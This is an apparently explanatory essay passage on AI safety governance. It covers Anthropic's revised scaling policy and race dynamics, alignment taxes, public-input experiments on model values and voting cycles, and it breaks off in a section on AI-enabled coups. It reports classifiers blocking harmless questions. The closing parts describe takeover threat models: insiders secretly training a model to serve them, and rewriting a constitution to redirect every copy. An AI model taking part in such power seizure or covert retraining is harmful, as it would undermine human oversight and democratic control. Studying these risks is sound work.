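- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.
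- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers the case where Anthropic is roughly level with a rival whose safeguards are poor. This is the case in which the old pledge would have required the greatest sacrifice from Anthropic and in which critics most wanted a pledge.

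To make up for the lost pledge, Anthropic added a public roadmap of safety goals, which it grades itself on, and a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report it must say whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It has also promised to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models make the added risk look small. When the case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing, the chief executive can't approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic also consults on changes to the policy. This is a real obstacle to quietly using competition as a justification. Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out a lot. Williams and Freund object that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides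 what to redact.

Anthropic has since tightened some of this. In April 2026 it gave the trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. It also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, although it gave up the obligation to pause in February.

### Why Anthropic gave it up

The official reason is a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately get a worse result than they could together. If one developer pauses while others don't, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. It admitted that this hadn't happened yet. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, was blunter in a *TIME* interview that Futurism quoted, saying that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little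 sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators.

In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons less related to competition. It had expected its thresholds to produce clear moments when it could take proof of danger to governments, but they turned out to be murky. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial it supported was inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Politics had also moved towards growth and competitiveness. Some of the higher safeguards may be impossible for one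 company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND says that security good enough to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky thinks the main problem was bad incentives. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of models crossing the next thresholds within about two years. He sees no plausible way to protect the weights against state-backed thieves by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting models so severely that the effect is similar. This gives a company a strong reason to decide that its model hasn't quite crossed the threshold, and he felt it was putting pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic published its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher,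 one of its thresholds, but conceded that ruling this out increasingly required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Crossing that threshold would have required a written safety case, and not by itself a pause, so this doesn't show anyone bending a result to keep training, but it does show how much room there was for judgement.

Karnofsky doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, though Anthropic put that diagnosis at the front of its policy. He says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He wanted them to push companies to prepare and to give regulators something to copy. He also fears that a unilateral pause before convincing evidence of danger would look like a false alarm. His position weakens the critics' case more than the official one does. If the race is a collective action problem, the remedy is agreements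 and regulation, and Williams and Freund reasonably complain that Anthropic wasn't pushing for regulation as hard as its own argument implied. But if Karnofsky is right, better coordination wouldn't do much, and incremental safety work is most of what a company can offer.

Both Anthropic and Karnofsky credit the old policy with the classifiers, separate models that screen questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Building them required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, which the teams gave because the requirement was public. This account comes from insiders, but it is plausible, and it suggests that a deadline works when staff can see how to meet it. Karnofsky says the urgency disappeared when staff turned to the next level, where the goals were "daunting and abstract".

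Williams and Freund started out rather negative about the rewrite and ended up more positive. They thought Anthropic could keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and publish more. They prefer the last option because it is at least honest. They worry that a real pause would have shown the world that Anthropic believed in the danger in a way that no report can, and that other companies that copied the old policy may now drop the pledge too without publishing more. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change subtitled "A Matter of Trust", raises the question of how far the company broke its promises. The change also gives rivals somewhat less reason to rely on any future promise from Anthropic, including the conditional ones in the new policy.

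### Staying at the frontier

Anthropic staff had long assumed that safety work requires being close to the frontier of AI development. In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group there, set out what he thought Anthropic or a similar developer would have to get right for broadly superhuman AI to go well. It is the closest thing to a description of success from inside the company, though it was his personal view.

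Bowman divides the work into three periods. In the first, before AI can transform the economy, Anthropic has to keep access to frontier models, work out how to align the early transformative ones and prepare its safeguards. In the second, AI systems do much of the safety research themselves. By the third, when models are broadly superhuman, the core safety problems must already be solved, because mistakes would happen too fast and be too large to recover from. Bowman gives no checklist items for the third period. He hopes that by then governments and other institutions, rather than Anthropic, will be making the big decisions.

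This is a modest ambition for a company, and it answers the suspicion that Anthropic plans to run the world. It also means that several of the critics' questions are about what comes after the checklist ends. Bowman made staying near the frontier perhaps the top priority of the first period, subject to the constraints in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which he expected might be very demanding. Anthropic changed those constraints when they looked likely to conflict with staying near the frontier.

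OpenAI had already written a similar allowance into its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also disclose the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

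The last condition limits how far a company can lower its safeguards, which Anthropic's 2025 footnote didn't do. But the limit depends on the least careful relevant rival. Since outsiders can't easily check a company's safeguards, two companies following the same clause could each honestly believe that its own are stronger, and both could keep lowering them. Even a company that cares only about safety has a reason to be almost as careless as a rival if it expects that rival to win otherwise.

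### What safety costs a competitor

The strength of this pressure depends on how much a lab must give up for safety. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written when he was at OpenAI, separates three meanings of "alignment tax". A performance tax is the loss in performance of an aligned model compared with an unaligned one. A development tax is the money, computing power and staff time spent on aligning the model. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having one safe enough to release.

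Leike proposed measuring the performance tax by how much extra computing power the aligned model needs, when in use, to match the unaligned model's performance. One way to regain performance is best-of-*n*, in which the model writes *n* answers and the system picks the best. If the aligned model always needs two answers where one would have done, it uses twice the computing power, a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it uses an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the computing power, a tax of 30%. Leike gave this figure as 40% because he counted all four answers as extra, although the unaligned model would also have had to write one.

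The exact size of the alignment tax matters less than how little of it customers will tolerate. Leike thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch suppliers. He pointed to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, though the products also differed in other ways. Some taxes are negative. Customers preferred InstructGPT because a model that tries to follow instructions is more useful, so competition favoured alignment in that respect. Companies have less reason to add protections that customers never notice or that get in their way.

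The development cost and delay that alignment adds have been shrinking for familiar kinds of training. Leike guessed that aligning InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop, and most of that expense doesn't grow with the size of the model. The process took nine months at first, and his team could later do it in three. He warned that this improvement wouldn't carry over to models that need new techniques, such as those whose work humans can't judge.

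Anthropic's experience fits these categories well. Level 3 safeguards imposed a development tax, and something of a performance tax whenever a classifier blocked a harmless question. Anthropic accepted both and called them reasonable. It would not commit to the delay of a pause, which at the next level would have been of unknown length.

How much a delay matters depends on the kind of race. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) draws much the same distinctions and applies them to possible futures. If the first system to reach some level improves itself so quickly that its owner gains a decisive advantage, a rival project will lose if it finishes 100 days late, even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. If AI takes over the economy over decades, a delay of a few months hardly matters, but small differences in cost and performance do. Anthropic's fear of falling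 behind makes most sense in the fast case, or if catching up is very hard.

Leike thinks an in-house system for automated alignment research can bear a far higher performance tax than a product because it has no customers to lose. If computing power for that research costs 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which a company could afford. A hundredfold increase would make it cost as much as the model itself. If the goal is a single solution that works for all later systems, all that matters is whether humanity can raise enough money to find it in time.

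But Leike saw that alignment taxes could compound if each aligned generation is taxed much more heavily than the last. Delay also still matters, he saw, because if alignment falls behind capabilities, somebody would have to slow down, "which would be a very difficult coordination problem". There can also be competition without customers, because chips used for safety research are unavailable for products and capabilities research. Leike's team at OpenAI later couldn't get the chips it had been promised.

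### A race in numbers

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of competitive pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its progress is *c* − *s*, and the team with the most progress wins. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, it causes a disaster that ruins everybody.

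A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

If two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3, the follower has nothing to lose, so it will drop its safety to zero if that gives it any chance of winning. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.3 and still finish just ahead. If it chose more, the follower would win with almost no safety. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 0.7. Neither team can do better by acting differently.

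Lower enmity makes the race much safer. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can let it win, which is worth (1 − *e*) × *s* to the follower, or overtake it by choosing a safety level just under *s* − 0.3, which is worth about *s* − 0.3. Overtaking is better for the follower only if *e* × *s* is more than 0.3, so the leader can choose safety up to 0.3 divided by *e* without giving the follower a reason to overtake. With enmity of 0.5 that limit is 0.6, and with enmity of 0.3 or below it is 1, which means no risk.

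The paper also found that information can raise the risk of disaster, because a team that knows exactly how far behind it is also knows how much safety it must sacrifice to catch up. Suppose two teams have full enmity, and their capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If they know both capabilities, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is two thirds. If they must choose their safety without knowing either capability, including their own, each settles on 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to a half. This somewhat weakens the case for companies publishing more about their models, although what Anthropic publishes about safeguards and dangers is different from information about who is ahead.

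Adding a third team to the model allows a test of Anthropic's claim that stopping alone would leave the world less safe. If the teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, with full enmity, the leader wins with safety of 0.3. If the leader drops out, the team on 0.6 wins with safety of only 0.1, so the chance of disaster rises from 0.7 to 0.9. If the runner-up drops out instead, the leader's margin and safety both rise to 0.4. In this model, a runner-up's departure never raises the risk, because it widens the leader's margin. A leader's departure can raise or lower the risk, depending on how close the remaining teams are in capability.

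So Anthropic's argument is sound for some positions in the race and wrong for others. It is strongest for a company well ahead of a tightly packed field and weakest for one close behind the leader. The first of Anthropic's remaining promises suits a leader, since it commits the company to using its lead to work on safety. A runner-up that wanted to do the most good perhaps should stop, and Anthropic's policy makes no equivalent promise for that case. The model leaves out Anthropic's other reason for staying in the race, which is that a frontier company produces safety research and influences policy. Someone who thinks those benefits are large will want Anthropic to stay even in second place.

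The model is also harsher than real life in some respects. The winner takes everything, whereas a real company that loses a product launch can try again next month. Every point of safety means one less point of progress, and there are no regulators, customers or agreements.

### Does cheaper safety solve the problem?

People who favour a narrow technical focus can reasonably reply that coordination is hard because safety measures are a burden on companies. If technical research makes that burden small enough, companies will adopt the measures without a treaty, and there will be less to coordinate. Leike's advice to make alignment taxes as low as possible rests partly on this argument.

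A small change to the race model supports the reply. Suppose the teams have no agreement and are as hostile as before, but each point of safety reduces progress by only half a point. The leader can then use its margin of 0.3 to reach a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls from 0.7 to 0.4. If each point of safety reduces progress by 0.3, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

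But the same calculation shows no benefit when the teams are tied, because a leader with no margin can't take any precaution that slows it down without losing its place. With full enmity and a margin of 0.01, halving how much safety slows a team raises the leader's safety level only from 0.01 to 0.02. Reducing that slowdown multiplies the effect of a lead but can't replace one. The closer the race, the less a better safety technique can achieve without agreements, regulation or lower enmity.

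In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe show that when states race to develop risky technologies, making safety easier to achieve can, under some conditions, lead them to take more risk. A made-up case illustrates one way this could happen. A follower can race or stay out. If it stays out, the leader takes its time and builds a safe system, which the follower values at 0.4. If it races, it has an even chance of winning, and its average prize is 0.7 if there is no disaster. When racing carries a 50% chance of disaster, it is worth 0.35, so the follower stays out. Then researchers find better safety methods, and the chance of disaster in a race falls to 30%. Racing is now worth 0.49, so the follower joins in, and the overall risk of disaster rises from zero to 30%.

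The hopeful result holds when the competitors are already racing, have some distance between them and put the savings into safety. The gloomy result holds only if danger had been holding someone back. In 2026 it is hard to argue that fear of disaster is keeping the leading AI companies out of the race, so the hopeful result seems closer to the truth for them, provided they aren't too closely matched. The gloomy result might apply to governments deciding whether to start a crash programme or hand military decisions to AI.

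Cost also affects which safeguards spread between companies. Anthropic has promised to try to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at comparable or lower cost, and Williams and Freund hope that other companies will promise the same. If they do, a cheap safeguard invented at one company could become normal at all of them. An expensive one, such as security that can keep out a determined state, would remain a recommendation until somebody could require it of every company.

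## Whose values: experiments with public input at OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2023, four months before he took charge of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Jan Leike suggested a way to decide what an AI system should do when the people it affects disagree. *A proposal for importing society's values*, which he published on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, was his own idea and not company policy. He describes the problem he had been working on as aligning one AI system with one human. He calls this a simplification that keeps much of what is hard and new about aligning an AGI.

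A company can let each user adjust an assistant to suit them, but some decisions have to hold for everyone. A chatbot has to respond in some way when a user asks for a racist joke or asks about abortion, and Leike expected later systems to help decide which drugs are safe to approve. OpenAI's employees were writing the rules for such cases themselves and often disagreed. Leike feared that without a better process, the answers would end up being whatever made the most money.

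### A simulated citizens' panel

Leike took deliberative democracy as his model. A small group of randomly chosen citizens studies a question, argues about it and reaches a decision. Running one such panel properly costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and can take months, whereas a chatbot faces millions of questions about values. At $200,000 each, panels on a million questions would cost $200 billion. Leike therefore wanted a language model to imitate the panels, in four steps:

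1. Hire people to pick out chatbot conversations that turn on values, such as those about politically sensitive subjects or grey areas in the company's rules. Leave out things like maths problems.
2. Pay people from many backgrounds to discuss these questions, with an AI assistant to find facts for them, and record what they say and decide. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views.
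3. Train a language model on the recordings to imitate each participant, given that person's page or two.
4. When a new question comes up, run many copies of the model with different backgrounds, have them discuss it, and combine their conclusions into an answer.

He imagined a button beside each of ChatGPT's answers that would let a user object to it. Pressing the button would start a simulated panel discussion of whether the answer was appropriate, which the user could read or join. If the panel found the answer inappropriate, the case could go to a human reviewer and then into the model's training. Real people would still take part in the important decisions.

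Much of the difficulty is in the second half of step 4, where somebody has to choose how to combine the conclusions. Leike considered letting the simulated people argue until they found a compromise, or having them rank the options and vote. He also considered quadratic voting, in which a minority can put more votes behind the subjects it cares about most. This is hard to run among real people, who have a reason to trade votes, but a simulation can prevent trading. He conceded that a bad method could spoil the exercise, and suggested repeating the simulation with other methods and participants to see how much the answer changed.

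He also acknowledged that the people recorded in step 2 would have far more influence than anyone else, that there would be nobody to blame if a decision turned out badly, and that most people wouldn't understand the technology that produced it. The most serious weakness seems to be the lack of real participation. Even if a model predicts someone's views accurately, that person has had no say, and so lacks one reason to accept the result that someone who lost a vote would have.

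Leike thought that AI systems could eventually replace the simulated participants, with each system much smarter than any person but closely aligned with one. Aligning AI with society would then reduce to his original problem of aligning one system with one human. This is a strong argument that technical work helps with the choice of values, but somebody would still have to decide who gets a system to represent them and how to combine the systems' votes.

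### What the companies tried

OpenAI's first experiment was a grant programme. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), the announcement from its nonprofit, offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams testing democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow, within the bounds of the law. Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries applied, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts picked the winners. Each team designed its own process, so there was no common sample or method. One team built a chatbot that put scenarios to people and wrote up their values on cards for them to check. Another gave people tokens to spread over many statements to show how strongly they felt about each.

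OpenAI's review of the programme, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), reports that many teams found opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and most teams had serious trouble reaching people with poor internet access. A team working in the Philippines struggled to transcribe its discussions because speech-recognition tools handled Tagalog and other local languages badly.

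The most encouraging result came from a team called Collective Dialogues. Every guideline that its process produced with American participants, including one on vaccine information, had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But in each session a small group felt strongly that an AI assistant should never refuse certain questions, and the majority outvoted them. One of the most popular clauses, with 85% support on average, was that the policy should be updated regularly, which people can easily agree on even when they disagree about the rules themselves.

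OpenAI said it would form a Collective Alignment team to build a system for putting public input into its models. Its review reports no change to a model already in use.

Anthropic's experiment with public input went as far as training a model. Its method, Constitutional AI, trains a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution, and uses an AI system to judge which of two answers fits the principles better. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that a small number of developers mostly set the values of AI models, "with little opportunity for the public to weigh in". In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution.

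The sample was roughly representative of US adults by age, gender, income and geography, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants used Polis, an online platform for large group discussions, to vote on proposed rules or add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers merged overlapping statements and reworded the popular ones into principles they could train on. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution matched those in Anthropic's own, but the public version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility.

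*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on the public constitution with one trained on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did about as well at language and maths. Both were research models, not the Claude that customers used. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. The public input therefore had a small effect on a deployed model, but it came from a sample of Americans, while people use Claude in many countries.

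The third experiment concerned rules that a company was using: OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They didn't read the Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the right behaviour is debatable, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and the participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement was over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

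The 80% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, random ranking would already score 50%. OpenAI pointed out that the model applying the Spec had also been trained on human preference data, so it may have agreed with people for reasons that had little to do with the Spec. The average could also be about the same whether the public accepted four-fifths of the rules or a fifth of people rejected nearly all of them. The second case would be much more troubling, and OpenAI left disagreement among participants for future research.

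OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether the wording brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. A researcher couldn't read the responses of millions of people, but this one noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent.

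Internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against OpenAI's safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the survey couldn't detect. OpenAI accepted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest, and said the accepted ones would appear in the next version of the Spec. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

Some of this filtering was reasonable. Participants judged each case in isolation, so someone might approve of erotica without thinking about children's safety, or of a persuasive political message without considering the effect of a million like it. A company that adopted every popular request would be reckless. Still, the public only gave evidence to the people who made the decisions. By 2025 OpenAI had researchers working on public input, so the criticism that nobody had this job was no longer true, but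 those researchers could only propose changes.

### Who writes the rules

OpenAI staff write and revise the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as an evolving document that combines background values with explicit rules, and presents public input as one way "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. The Spec ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's platform-wide rules above instructions from businesses that build on its models and from users. But the 2025 experiment was least likely to change those platform-wide rules. OpenAI also decides what the Spec's wording means, and when the researchers needed an authoritative reading, they got it from internal review.

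In January 2026, Anthropic published a long new constitution for Claude, written by its staff with the philosopher Amanda Askell as the main author. Where Claude's principals disagree about safety, the constitution gives the final say to Anthropic's official decision-making processes. Anthropic says this is because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, not because it has any special wisdom. That is a sensible reason for Anthropic to control Claude's safety rules today, but a weaker one for it to decide what Claude should say about religion or politics, since being liable for a product doesn't make a company representative of its users.

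In both companies, employees write the document, and the company approves it and can change it. Neither has given an outside public body a vote on the text. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the model spec a list of the model's values and says it has attracted little interest because it has been boring so far, since existing AIs are chatbots. It would be hard to call the document boring if it guided a system that approves drugs.

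### What better oversight leaves open

Some disputes about values are partly disputes about facts, and scalable oversight could help settle the factual part. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) predicts that feedback from a broader group would generally be more accurate on factual questions, as well as fairer. But two people can agree on every fact about abortion, with the best AI assistance available, and still want a chatbot to handle the subject differently. They can use oversight to check whether the model followed its rule, but not to decide whether the rule is right.

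Even with one user, it is also unclear what counts as doing what that person wants. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes between aligning a system with a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can differ in an ordinary case, such as when a landlord tells an AI system to write a letter ordering a tenant to leave by Friday.

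- Following the instruction means writing that letter.
- Following the intention means noticing that he wants the tenant out lawfully and that a Friday deadline would be invalid, then drafting a proper notice.
- Following his preferences could mean going by what he has chosen before. It could also mean going by what he would choose if he knew that an eviction costs more than a payment plan.
- Serving his interests could mean pressing for the payment plan even though he is too angry to want it.
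- Following values means asking whether it is right to evict this family at all.

Intent alignment, the usual aim of single-lab plans, is closest to the second of these. In all but the last, the tenant hardly matters except as someone the law protects from the landlord. Once the system has to judge what is right, someone must decide whose moral views it should use. Gabriel thinks AI designers should look for principles that people with very different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to find the one true morality and build it in.

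Korinek and Balwit's distinction between direct and social alignment covers the same gap, with examples from business. Ted builds a system to screen job applications and leaves out race to make it fair, but the system infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment because the system doesn't do what Ted wants. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on his social network. It works, but it also makes politics more polarised, and he keeps using it. His system is directly aligned but socially misaligned. Better oversight would help Ted find his mistake, but it wouldn't show Mark anything he doesn't already know about his system.

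Korinek and Balwit don't think full social alignment is possible in practice, since it would require weighing everyone's welfare. They think a society can still agree that some outcomes are better than others, and that AI systems can follow these shared judgments. In the landlord's case, nearly everyone would agree that the letter mustn't threaten violence, though they may never agree on whether he should send a letter at all. Holding operators to even these shared judgments requires laws, social norms and other outside pressure, because people like Mark have no reason to adopt them on their own.

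### When every rule loses a vote

A company might hope to avoid these problems by letting the majority decide. Suppose users often ask a chatbot to write something persuasive about abortion, and the company must choose whether the chatbot should decline, present both sides, or argue for whichever side the user picks. The public is split into three equal groups. The first fears that AI will sway elections. The second wants open debate. The third thinks a tool should do what its user asks, but it distrusts the company's idea of balance and would prefer a refusal to a two-sided answer.

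| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears AI influence | Decline | Both sides | Argue |
| Wants open debate | Both sides | Argue | Decline |
| Wants an obedient tool | Argue | Decline | Both sides |

Two of the three groups prefer declining over setting out both sides, two prefer setting out both sides over arguing, and two prefer arguing over declining. Whichever policy the company adopts, two-thirds of the public would prefer the same alternative. Each group's ranking makes sense, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Such cycles have been known in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, since the Marquis de Condorcet described them in the eighteenth century.

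The company could hold two rounds, with the winner of the first facing the remaining policy. But the policy left out of the first round always wins the second, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. For example, if the first vote is between arguing and setting out both sides, declining wins in the end. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second doesn't help, because every policy gets three points.

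Real opinions won't form a cycle if they lie along a single scale and everyone likes a policy less the further it is from their favourite. The cycle here occurs because the third group prefers both ends of the scale to the middle. Measuring how strongly people feel, as Leike's quadratic voting would, could also break the tie. But the company would then have to make another value judgment, about whether fear of manipulated elections should count for more than irritation at a refusal.

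Another way to resolve disagreement is to find a policy that nobody has thought of yet. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Find Agreement Among Humans with Diverse Preferences* describes a language model trained to write statements that a divided group would approve of as much as possible. This can work when people have overlooked a compromise, but there may not be one.

Letting each user choose a policy would satisfy the second and third groups but not the first, which worries about what the chatbot writes for other people. OpenAI invests in this kind of personalisation but admits that defaults are powerful. The limits on what users may choose also have to be the same for everyone.

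*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects aligning AI with preferences, whether those of a user, a developer or humanity as a whole. It proposes that everyone with a stake in a system negotiate standards suited to its social role. A school tutor might set out both sides of an issue, while a campaign's writing tool argues for one. This seems more promising than a single vote because it breaks one very hard question into several that people have some practice in answering, such as what duties teachers and doctors have. But someone must still decide who has a stake, and a general-purpose chatbot has a less settled role than a tutor.

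### The critics' case

Critics of technical alignment work emphasised this gap in 2023. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate for the critical questions. They argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it, could truly limit the dangers. They also noted that the big companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current products. At a workshop described by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), Seth Lazar argued that the best hope for setting goals like "safety" is to combine deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

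Jessica Dai's essay *The Artificiality of Alignment*, which also appeared in *The Gradient*, criticizes intent alignment itself. She argues that it makes the problem look tractable by assuming that the intent is known, clear and uncontested. Companies train for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which she accepts as reasonable aims for a chatbot, but she asks why they chose those values over others. She also points out that a rough average of people's opinions is easier to build than a way of handling disagreement. She suspects that alignment research often amounts to product development, since the same training produces a chatbot that customers will pay for.

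Stephen Casper has since made a similar complaint. In *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, he remarks that it is convenient for companies that the alignment goals they say are necessary to prevent a catastrophe could also bring them trillions of dollars.

Being good for business doesn't make a method wrong, and Dai more or less admits this when she says she isn't asking the companies to stop. Her point about averages is harder to answer. All three experiments looked mainly for what people had in common, and OpenAI's 2025 study did so explicitly. That is a sensible place to start, but it leaves out the cases that made people ask whose values AI should follow.

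In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger criticised the British government for filling its new AI taskforce with technical experts. They asked which of those experts was trained to say "whose values and intentions" an AI system should follow, and gave examples of past harm from narrow expertise. Engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average man, and women died in crashes at much higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, often missed dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients during the Covid pandemic.

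These examples show a lack of expertise more than a disagreement about values. Hardly anyone thought that more women should die in car crashes, and a wider range of experts could have given the engineers the facts they lacked about the people they were designing for. On abortion, adding a sociologist and a lawyer to the team would help it understand the dispute but wouldn't give it the authority to settle it. Single-lab plans lack both wider expertise and legitimate authority, and hiring can supply only the expertise.

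### Can the technique come first?

The usual defence is that the choice of values matters little until a company can make a model follow them. Even a constitution with universal public approval would be worth little if the model ignored it. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that nobody can tell whether technical research will help humanity without a picture of how people and institutions will use the results. One reader agreed that an AI which does what its user wants could destroy the world, but said he would describe this as "we successfully aligned AI and things went wrong anyway". On this view, separating alignment from the problem of how aligned AI is used lets people work on each properly.

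Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that the training method can be separated from the choice of values. Huang and colleagues used the same kind of training with two different constitutions and got two working models. The engineers didn't need a new technique for the public's values, and members of the public could contribute without understanding the training. If the constitutions are interchangeable, it makes sense for one group to improve the training while another debates what the constitution should say.

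OpenAI's experiment is evidence that a written specification does not fully determine a model's behavior. The Model Spec says that a model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". OpenAI admits that this line can be read in many ways, which lead to different rankings, and that the reading depends partly on which model applies the Spec. No written rule covers every case, so even a model that follows a rule reliably has to fill the gaps with what it has learned, much of it from training that engineers design.

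The training method itself may also favour some values over others. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) presents evidence that standard alignment procedures might reduce the range of views a model expresses. If so, a company that avoided taking sides could still release a model that leans towards one. The paper is tentative about this, but the possibility gives the technical team a reason to measure the range of views before and after training, which is within its competence. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of training on human feedback, goes further and argues that people need to negotiate what counts as safe in the setting where a system is used.

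"First" also means something different for a research programme than for a company with customers. Researchers can study how to make a model follow any set of values and choose the values later, but a company that releases a chatbot has already chosen how it will answer questions about abortion, for example. Millions of people will get used to those answers while the research continues. Leike's team could fairly leave democratic input to others, but OpenAI was making choices about values in the meantime.

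So different people can do the two tasks, but the technical staff will still have to make some decisions about values. The choice of values also remains urgent if the technical work succeeds. A bad change to a constitution does limited damage while models follow it loosely, but once they follow it exactly, anyone who can rewrite it can redirect every copy of the model at once, perhaps to seize power.

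## AI-enabled coups and misuse: when an aligned model serves a harmful user

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. It considers systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, hacking and other skills useful for taking power. Nobody is known to have attempted a coup of this kind, so the argument depends on how past coups worked and what AI would change.

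Single-lab plans offer little protection against AI-enabled coups, because a model could pass every test of intent alignment and still take part in one. Public input on the model's values wouldn't help much either if someone inside the company could secretly train the model to serve them instead.

### Why coups have needed people

Even a dictator needs people to drive the tanks, run the ministries and keep the power stations going, and those people can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent troops into Moscow. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. Davidson and colleagues think that needing other people's cooperation spreads power through society, and that AI could end that need by doing the soldiers' and officials' jobs.

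Plots would also become easier to hide. Suppose everyone who knows about a plot has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 100 people has about a 37% chance of staying secret (0.99^100). If AI does the work of 95 of them, leaving five people who know, the chance rises to about 95%.

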